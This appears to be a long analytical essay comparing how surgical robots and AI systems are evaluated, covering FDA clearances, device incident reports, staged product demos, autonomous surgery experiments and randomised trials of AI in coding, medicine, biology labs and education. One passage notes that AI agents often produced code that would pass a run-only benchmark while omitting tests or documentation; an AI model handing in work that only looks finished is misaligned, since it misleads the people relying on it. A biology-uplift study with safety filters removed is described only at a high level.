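The resemblance to surgical robots is closest in medicine, where most AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) process, as the da Vinci did. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. The FDA had cleared 668 of them through 510(k). About a third of AI devices cleared this way trace back to products without AI, much as the da Vinci's clearance relied partly on ordinary keyhole instruments.

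Lin and colleagues read the summaries of evidence that the FDA publishes for each device. Almost half did not mention a study design. Six devices had data from randomised trials, and three had data on patient outcomes.

A larger review, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), looked for evidence beyond those summaries. It covered every AI device authorised by December 2025, and the researchers could link 34 of them to registered trials. The main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate in 28 of these trials, and an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life in three. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34.

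The review probably understates how much research exists. It looked for papers tied to registered trials and found them for 12 devices, under 1 per cent. Lin and colleagues searched by product and manufacturer, and found related research for 39 per cent of the devices they studied. Many of those papers may be about accuracy, though, and a program that finds more tumours helps patients only if doctors act on the result and treatment works.

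Some devices also don't need an outcome trial. The FDA's list includes body scanners that use AI to sharpen images, and it would be wasteful to follow thousands of patients for years to test each improvement. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare AI with other devices, so the gap may be normal for all devices. The da Vinci's history suggests that it is, since the FDA cleared one later model on bench tests alone. But a program that sets the order in which doctors read scans, or shows surgeons where an artery is, can do serious harm if it is wrong.

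TruDi is one such device. It had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent added AI to it in 2021. According to Tuoi Tre News, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events afterwards. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured, most of them allegedly after the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes are suing. One suit claims that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology, a claim Reuters could not verify.

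Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but nobody has published how many operations used the system in each period. If surgeons used it ten times as often after 2021, the rate of problems may not have risen. The FDA also warns that several reports can describe one incident and that reports alone cannot establish blame. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Of the 1,401 reports Reuters found about AI devices of all kinds, only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

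Recalls are somewhat better evidence because researchers can compare them with recalls of other devices. Reuters cites research that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43 per cent of them within a year of authorisation. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Early recalls suggest that makers are finding some faults in use that testing before sale might have caught. The FDA unit that specialised in assessing AI lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in early 2025, after layoffs began. The government says the agency still applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products.

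### What the demonstrations left out

An older case shows how a company can make a demonstration look better than the product. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself to the company's offices. Reuters reported in January 2023 that Ashok Elluswamy, who directed Tesla's Autopilot software, had testified that the car followed a route mapped in advance. Drivers had taken control during test runs, and one car had hit a fence while trying to park. Elluswamy said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build, not what customers could buy in 2016.

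In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat with someone who was drawing and moving objects, but Google told Bloomberg that it had given the model still images and written prompts. In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had shortened the answers and cut the delays, and a Gemini leader, Oriol Vinyals, said that the prompts and answers were real. Google later released models that can talk about live video. The demonstration was therefore a reasonable guide to later models, but a customer who bought Gemini that month would not have got what the video showed.

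Researchers testing autonomous surgical robots have been more open about the conditions of their tests. The table shows who or what was in control in five of their experiments.

| Experiment | Tissue | What the robot did itself | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, 2021 | Live pigs | Joined pieces of bowel | Chose among plans the robot generated | Completed in living animals |
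| SRT-H, 2025 | Eight pig gallbladders outside the body | Clipped and cut the duct and artery | Did not intervene | 8 of 8 |
| SurgVIL, 2026 | Training pad and pig organs | Picked up a needle | Supplied demonstrations for training | 85% on the pad, 5% on pig organs |
| Appendix removal, 2026 | Four live rabbits | Moved the instruments within each phase | Chose the phase and supervised | 3 of 4 |
| Humanoid robots, 2026 | Two live pigs | Nothing without a surgeon steering | Steered the robots and placed clips by ordinary laparoscopy | Two gallbladder operations |

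According to The Independent, STAR, described in *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and Kam, 2021), needed specially marked tissue and a tightly controlled setting. SRT-H learned from demonstrations instead. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one AI model to decide the next step and another to move the instruments. According to the project page, *SRT-H* (2025), they used about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. The page also shows the robot missing its target or reaching for both tubes at once, then correcting itself.

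Success meant completing 17 short tasks in a row. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a related simulator study, gives detailed criteria for the same kind of work. A clip counts if it closes around the correct tube and stays on, and a cut counts if the scissors close between the second and third clips. These are sensible tests of whether a robot can do the job, but tests on an organ outside the body can't show whether a patient would bleed to death or leak bile a week later.

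Eight successes are also too few to establish safety, because the true failure rate could still be as high as 37 per cent. In Medicare data, the rate of severe bile duct injury after laparoscopy is 0.2 per cent. A robot would have to complete about 1,500 operations without such an injury before anyone could be reasonably confident that its rate was no higher.

A later study from the same laboratory shows how much a robot's success can depend on the setting. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to pick up a needle from a practice pad. One version succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts on the pad but 5 per cent on pig organs. Adding videos of real surgery to its training raised its success rate on the organs to 50 per cent. A hospital could have watched an honest video of the robot working on the pad and learned almost nothing about how it handles tissue.

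The rabbit experiment is closer to real surgery because the animals were alive and the robot cut with an electric current. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, do not claim full autonomy. A surgeon had to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in, because the phase-recognition software failed with the camera used in the experiment.

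Such details often disappear in retellings. The surgeon Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, writes that AI-trained robots have performed gallbladder removals autonomously, but does not mention that SRT-H did part of the operation on organs from pigs. Jacobs was arguing for stricter standards, so even a cautious reader of the research can overestimate what the robot did. ABC News credited the robots in its headline, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026). Shi (2026), in *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*, says at the top that surgeons controlled the robot remotely, and *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) explains that the surgeons placed the clips by ordinary laparoscopy because no clip applier fitted the robot.

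### Where buyers have been careful

According to TechRound, Axel Krieger, who led the SRT-H team, thinks today's surgical robots have succeeded without reducing complications compared with ordinary keyhole surgery. He sees this as one reason to try something new.

Some surgeons who buy this equipment have become harder to impress. Becker's reports that use of robots and computer assistance in American spine surgery levelled off in 2026 after early growth, though some use may be missing from the records. One surgeon tried an expensive robot in more than 15 cases and found it no more efficient or reliable than the navigation system he already had. Several thought AI in the operating room was overhyped but saw value in software that writes up patients' notes. Another said an automated system for sorting patients had doubled the number his clinic could see and increased operations by about 10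 per cent.

Companies outside medicine have held back too. In McKinsey's survey, the share of smaller organisations scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, stayed at 22 per cent between 2025 and 2026, while the share of large organisations doing so rose from 27 to 40 per cent. About a fifth of respondents said running costs had limited their use of AI. A hospital that has paid two million dollars for a robot has a reason to keep using it, but a company that pays for AI as it uses it can more easily cut back when the cost exceeds the benefit.

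## What happens when AI that does well in tests is put to use?

The results are mixed, and usually less impressive than the test scores. Swedish radiologists found more breast cancers with AI while doing less work. Clinicians in Nairobi made fewer errors when AI checked their decisions, but their patients did not clearly recover better. Experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, and members of the public who asked a chatbot about symptoms did no better than people who used other sources.

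Most of these trials used AI systems that newer ones now outperform, so the trials are better evidence about how people work with AI than about what the best models can do now.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues tested whether chatbots help ordinary people make medical decisions. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. They randomly assigned each person to use either one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked.

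When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with less than 44.2 per cent for people using them. The people with AI did no better than the comparison group on either question.

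Some users left out relevant symptoms, and some did not act on a correct suggestion. But the models' own advice on what to do was wrong more than four times in ten, so better communication would have solved only part of the problem. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or might be too frightened to do so.

Few researchers have watched people use chatbots for their health. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviews 138 uses by patients and the public, 96 of them to find health information. In most of the articles on finding information, researchers rated the chatbot's answers or asked people what they thought of the chatbot. When researchers found gains, they had usually measured how readable a text was or how well people understood it soon afterwards, not whether anyone's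 health improved.

Better design and some training may help. *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, written by the chatbot's developers, describes a randomised trial with more than 2,100 participants. The developers had designed the chatbot with local residents and gave lessons in using it. They report significant improvements in health awareness and the quality of consultations, though neither is the same as better health.

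### Programmers who felt faster than they were

Between February and June 2025, METR, the non-profit that later assessed Anthropic's progress, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR then decided at random, with even odds, whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

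The researchers measured the effect as a percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

By this measure, the tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The raw averages differed by 34 per cent, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers adjusted for that.

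Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39 per cent, and experts in machine learning 38 per cent. The developers could judge fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI.

Screen recordings help to explain the result. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. The projects were also hard for an AI new to them, as they averaged more than a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well. Becker and colleagues warned that people working on new projects or unfamiliar code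 might well be faster with AI.

METR (2026) published a follow-up in February. The experiment began in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original trial. For those ten, AI now reduced task time by an estimated 18 per cent (with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4 per cent (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

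Both estimates are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks they are probably too low. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder still. Surgeons had the same trouble with their trials once patients wanted the robot.

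METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster. The 2025 finding of a slowdown is therefore out of date, but the study is still good evidence that people can badly misjudge their own speed, because the developers' impression differed from the measured result by about 40 percentage points.

This makes later self-reports hard to interpret. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. Their answers suggest that it had multiplied the value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. The survey does not contradict the trial, because it covered different people and asked about value instead of speed. However, METR saw tentative reasons to think the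 answers were too high.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

AI models beat experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, which has led to fears that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

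The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to complete tasks that model the steps of building a virus. They had no instructors and had to work out which materials to order. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

With only nine successes in total, the trial could not have detected a modest effect. The interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers therefore compared progress on 22 steps, and people with AI were ahead at 21 of them. In cell culture, the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated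 1.4 times as likely with AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

AI helped least when a task needed exact details. The models could give step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong chemicals. People with AI ordered their materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source. Over the weeks, people with AI grew less convinced that it was helping, even as the other group came to believe more strongly that it would have helped them.

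A laboratory manager choosing a tool would want to see finished experiments and would find little benefit in these results. Someone worried about misuse should pay more attention to the partial progress, because a person who gets further before failing may succeed with more time or a better model.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial, MASAI, tested AI on a narrow, repeated task with an established routine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The trial, which recruited from April 2021 to December 2022, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. According to Femtech Insider, the AI system was Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical.

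The AI gave each mammogram in its group a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. Radiologists still made the decisions, but most mammograms needed one reader instead of two.

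Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44 per cent and increased the number of cancers found by 29 per cent. A screening service short of radiologists would value the reduced workload even if the AI helped find no extra cancers.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after one screening has missed them and before the next is due. These tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

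Chance could easily explain this difference, which the AusDoc headline describes as a 12 per cent cut. The confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 per cent more. The researchers had planned to accept up to 20 per cent more as non-inferior, so AI narrowly passed. The proper conclusion is that radiologists did little more than half as much reading without missing many more cancers, and they may have missed fewer.

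Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. There were 38 large interval cancers with AI and 48 without it.

According to the published rates, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may prevent a dangerous cancer later for some women, but others may be treated for a tumour that would never have harmed them. The researchers designed the trial to measure screening accuracy, so it cannot show how many women are in each group or whether fewer will die.

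### Advice for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship but is not a doctor. Its AI Consult tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means possible danger, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

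One of these officers told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a baby home with an undetected heart defect if AI Consult had not been checking her work. A story like this could persuade clinics to adopt the tool, but Penda has gone well beyond collecting stories and has tested it twice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians the AI tool. Independent doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had it. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with the tool, or one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error avoided for every 14.

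OpenAI paid for that study and helped analyse it. A team mostly from outside Penda then ran a randomised trial from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

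| Study | Measure | What it describes | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Diagnostic errors | Clinicians' work | 16% fewer |
| Korom and colleagues | Treatment errors | Clinicians' work | 13% fewer |
| Korom and colleagues | Patient not feeling better at a follow-up call | Patients' outcome | 3.8%, against 4.3% without AI; not significant |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | Clinicians' work | Odds 1.74 times as high |
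| Agweyu and colleagues | Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | Clinicians' work | Odds 1.71 times as high |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failure within 14 days | Patients' outcome | 2.2%, against 2.0% without AI; not significant |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Death or a stay in hospital | Patients' outcome | 0.3%, against 0.4% without AI; not significant |

Both studies found better clinical work but no clear improvement in patients' outcomes. The clinical measures are surrogates for those outcomes, as blood loss was in surgery. They are fairly good surrogates because a wrong diagnosis can hurt a patient, but most people who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the clinician records. In the trial, about 98 per cent of patients had no treatment failure, with or without AI.

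Such a low rate of treatment failure leaves little room for improvement and makes any improvement hard to detect. If AI prevented a quarter of failures, the rate would fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent. A trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop, and more to account for differences between clinicians. This trial's analysis included about 4,700 in each group.

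The apparent benefit also depends on statistical adjustment. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower, with an interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The two groups differed greatly in size at some clinics. At one, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw rates are misleading and adjusting for the clinic is right. But a result that changes direction when adjusted is a weak basis for claiming a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, with an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

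The tool may still be worth having. It cost about four US cents per patient, and antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents. Reviewers found no serious harm caused by the AI, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, so a clinic with lower standards might gain more.

### What students can do once the AI is gone

Education researchers have an advantage over surgeons because they can take the tool away and test what the student has learned. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the evidence on generative AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers in their repository by the end of June, they identified 52 strong enough to show cause and effect, up from 20 in their previous review. An AI model did the first sorting and may have missed some good studies, but well-designed ones are clearly a small minority.

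The studies used tools ranging from general chatbots to purpose-built tutors, so the review has no single result. Students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand new material than when they used it to produce their work, but neither use helped consistently.

In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 American undergraduates, students who used AI to study an unfamiliar technical subject knew more about it than students who used traditional sources, both immediately and a week later. Students who mainly used AI to draft an essay wrote better essays while they had it, but the improvement disappeared when they had to write without help. The researchers did not assign students to these two ways of using AI, so different kinds of students may have chosen each one.

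Gardella and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared programming with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and programming with a human partner. Copilot improved the work at the time, but its users did no better than the others when they worked alone about a week later. The study had only 22 participants, so it is weak evidence on its own.

Chung and colleagues ran a larger experiment, in which 770 Taiwanese high school students took a five-month programming course. All the students had the same tutor based on GPT-4o. For some, the system chose the next exercise based on how they were working, while the rest followed a fixed sequence. The adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without AI, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Because both groups had the tutor, this difference measures the benefit of better-chosen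 exercises, not of having an AI tutor.

Students often liked AI even when they learned no more from it. Henze and colleagues asked 50 student teachers in Germany to analyse physics data with either a chatbot or a spreadsheet. Those with the chatbot enjoyed the work more and thought the method more effective, but the difference in learning was not significant. A school that judged the chatbot by a satisfaction survey would reach the wrong conclusion, as the developers in METR's study did about their speed. Enjoyment may still be useful if it keeps students studying, but Walker and colleagues found little evidence yet on effects lasting more than a week or so.

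### Why good answers do not always lead to good results

Part of the gap comes from the tasks that testers choose. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which developers wrote a very basic web server 56 per cent faster with AI. Such a server resembles many examples a model will have seen in training, and the job was finished once the program passed some automatic tests. Real projects require more, and Becker and colleagues had early evidence that an AI agent working alone could often write the core of a solution to the tasks in METR's trial but usually left out documentation or important tests. A benchmark that checked only whether the code ran would have counted many of these attempts as successes.

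People also have to ask the right question and recognise a good answer. Suppose a model gives the right advice 92 per cent of the time when it has all the facts, users supply all the facts 70 per cent of the time, and they follow good advice 60 per cent of the time. If success needs all three and they are independent, only about 39 per cent of cases succeed (0.92 × 0.70 × 0.60). Improving the model to 99 per cent would raise this to just under 42 per cent, while persuading people to follow good advice 80 per cent of the time would raise it to about 52 per cent.

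In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 per cent of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the alerts' advice fully in only 20 per cent of cases and partly in another 57 per cent. The experts thought 72 per cent of the clinicians' decisions about the alerts were unjustified.

Penda had met this problem in the first month of its earlier study, when clinicians who saw the alerts left almost as many serious problems unresolved as colleagues who did not. Some were writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so any advice would have come too late. After managers arranged coaching and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues, the clinicians began to act on more of the alerts.

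Telling people to trust AI more would create a different problem. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on 736 decisions about skin conditions. The researchers deliberately showed them wrong answers from the model on some questions, without warning them. The doctors were more accurate with AI overall, but they also relied on it when it was wrong. A clinic therefore needs its staff to follow the AI's good advice and reject its bad advice, which is harder than always following it or always ignoring it.

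People have to check an AI's answers to know which are usable, and checking takes time. Suppose a programming task takes an hour by hand, and asking an AI and checking its answer takes 25 minutes. If the answer is unusable, the developer still has to do the task by hand. If 44 per cent of answers are usable, roughly the rate at which developers in METR's study accepted suggestions, the average time is 25 + 0.56 × 60, or about 59 minutes, so AI saves almost no time. If 80 per cent are usable, the average falls to 37 minutes. This may be why a moderate improvement in the tools could turn a slowdown into a speedup within a year.

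Even when one person works faster, the organisation may not. A new software feature might take ten days: four to write the code, two for a colleague to review it, and four for planning, testing and waiting. If AI halves the writing time, the feature takes eight days. If the AI's code is also longer and takes three days to review, the feature takes nine days, so the customer gets it only 10 per cent sooner even though the developer wrote the code twice as fast.

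*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review times, bugs per developer and failures per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. The comparisons were not randomised, so other changes at the companies may have contributed. The review's summaries also need checking, because it describes the original developers' result as essentially unchanged in METR's follow-up study, when they had gone from 19 per cent slower with AI to 18 per cent faster.

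Teaching has a similar bottleneck, because more feedback can help students only as far as they learn from it. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Lu and colleagues in which university teaching assistants with AI suggestions gave better feedback, and nearly twice as much of it, in the same time. Their students improved the work they were revising but did not do significantly better on a later test.

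Finally, AI can look better than it is when it is compared with a weak alternative. Heldreth and colleagues gave 58 American high school students either a plain digital textbook or an AI version that adapted the text and added quizzes, feedback and reminders to review. The students with the AI version remembered more, but quizzes help people remember even without AI, and the study cannot separate their effect from that of the other features. Studies that compare robotic surgery with open surgery instead of laparoscopy have the same weakness.

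The comparison can also be with work that nobody would have done without AI. One way to estimate the benefit of AI is to ask how long a person would need to produce the same code by hand. Suppose a developer with AI spends a total of four hours on a feature that would take five hours by hand and elaborate charts that would take fifteen. That looks like a fivefold gain, with 20 hours of work done in four. But if the charts were worth only an hour's work, the developer has done six hours' worth in four, a gain of 50 per cent. Epoch AI, which used AI models to make such estimates, says one reason to treat them as an upper limit on the time saved is that engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

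### When tests make AI look worse than it is

AI can also do better in use than in tests. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that when AI seems to misjudge how urgently a patient needs care, the format of the test may be partly responsible. For example, a test that makes a model choose one of four options cannot give credit for asking about a missing symptom, which a good nurse might do. A model that fails such a test could still be useful in a real conversation, although Bean and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to assume so.

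Results also depend on the user's skill. Anand and Idan gave 179 students, most of them studying engineering in the United States, three days to learn about machine learning with ChatGPT or with other sources. Students with ChatGPT learned more on average, and those who were better at writing prompts and checking the answers gained the most. The average for all users can therefore understate the benefit to a skilled one, as it did for surgeons who had mastered the robot. But practice alone may not be enough. In METR's first trial, developers did not clearly improve during their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

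A trial can also miss the tasks on which AI helps most. One developer in METR's follow-up admitted to leaving out tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, for fear of having to do them without AI. If those estimates were right, the result excluded the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

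## Where does the comparison between surgical robots and AI fail?

The history of surgical robots is a poor guide to AI work that anyone can check immediately, such as a mathematical proof, and to harms too large to wait for. Critics can also object that AI changes too fast for trials, that it has too many uses to test them all, and that people will die if we wait for evidence. These objections have some merit, but surgeons faced milder versions of all three.

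### A model may be gone before its trial reports

Intuitive released new da Vinci models while surgeons were still testing old ones, but each did much the same job as the last. AI changes faster. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) reports that developers replace a family of models every six to nine months, while a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication. The paper examined 11,628 records on language models in medicine. In early 2023, the newest model named in a study was about four months old on average at publication. By mid-2026 the average was about eighteen months. For randomised trials over the whole period, the median was 21 months.

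Some of this delay was avoidable. In 62 per cent of the randomised trials, researchers had tested a model family that its developer no longer updated. The slowness of trials probably contributed too, because the longer a trial takes, the more likely the developer is to stop updating the model before it ends. Bin Tareaf and colleagues instead blame the choice of model, because among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other research. However, only 22 trials tested such a family.

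An old trial can still be useful if its finding does not depend much on the model tested. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, suggests that findings about accuracy, rankings and refusals go out of date quickly, while those about trust, learning and workflow often last longer. Nobody has yet tested this proposal, but accuracy can certainly change fast. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of the tasks in one programming benchmark and its successor GPT-5 solved 74.9 per cent, although the test set-up had also changed. METR's developer trials produced findings of both kinds. The slowdown had gone within a year, but there is no obvious reason to expect better tools to make people judge their own speed correctly.

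Findings about how people use advice may well last. In one experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted a model's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same while the model's accuracy rose from 80 to 95 per cent, people would accept about 3 wrong suggestions in every 100 answers instead of 12, but reject about 22 right ones instead of 18. Rejecting good advice would then be about seven times as common as accepting bad advice, although some people who rejected good advice would still reach the right answer.

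The rates of these two mistakes also vary. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public at identifying aircraft. In both groups, people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A hospital can therefore expect its staff to make both mistakes with a new model, but it can't use an old trial to predict how often they will make each one.

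Some evidence also suggests that models keep failing in similar ways. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) classified failures in chats from 2023 and 2024, then had current models answer real questions from the same collection. The mix of failures was quite similar across models. But the test covered only single replies, so it would have missed failures that develop over a long conversation.

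### When anyone can check the work

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which move every point of a space in a linear way, as rotating or stretching does. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every operator maps at least one line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional setting that is important in physics, maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero point and the whole space. Claude proved that this is false by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

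Mathematicians had reason to be wary of announcements about the invariant subspace problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes how Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer in 2013. Someone found a gap within days, and Gallardo and Cowen withdrew the paper. Per Enflo posted another proof of the opposite answer in 2023, but other mathematicians never accepted it.

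Claude's proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the ones before. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out, no machine checks that the theorem written in Lean is the one people care about, so a person has to.

Outsiders checked the proof within four days. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how they rebuilt the proof on their own computer, ran it through three separate checkers, and traced the definitions to confirm that the theorem was about Hilbert space. They also removed the condition that the subspace must be closed, which makes the statement false, and confirmed that Lean then rejected the proof.

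Whether a theorem is true doesn't depend on who announced it or what they stood to gain. This proof would still be correct if Claude had failed at a thousand other problems first. Those failures would matter to someone who wanted to know whether the model will solve the next problem, and one proof is about as informative on that question as one video of a good operation.

Most useful work can be only partly checked right away. A programmer can see within minutes whether a program passes its tests, but may need months to find out whether colleagues can maintain it. A biopsy can soon confirm that a suspicious spot on a mammogram is cancer, but the benefit of finding it early takes years to appear, and some women get none. Medical advice is even harder to judge in advance. In the abstract of *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues report that neither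 benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the failures they saw when real people asked chatbots about symptoms.

A demonstration can be enough for a buyer who wants only a result that anyone can check, such as a mathematician who wants a theorem, but not for a clinic that wants healthier patients.

### No trial can show that "AI works"

No single trial can settle whether an AI model works, because people use the same model to write letters, find bugs and ask about chest pain. No trial settled whether the surgical robot works either. Researchers had to compare it with a particular alternative for each operation, and the results differed. They can likewise test AI on one task with one group of users.

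AI has far more uses than a surgical robot. The FDA could list the operations for which it had cleared the da Vinci, but nobody can list everything that people will ask a chatbot. Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted 84 randomised trials across 14 areas of medicine, an average of six per area. Of 678 records on AI agents in medicine, only seven described a randomised, controlled or prospective study. Researchers will never test most uses of AI, though many are too trivial to need testing.

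The results of an AI trial also may not apply to other users or longer periods. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a tool may help novices a great deal and experts not at all. An experiment that lasts an hour can't show whether workers learn new skills or come to depend on the tool.

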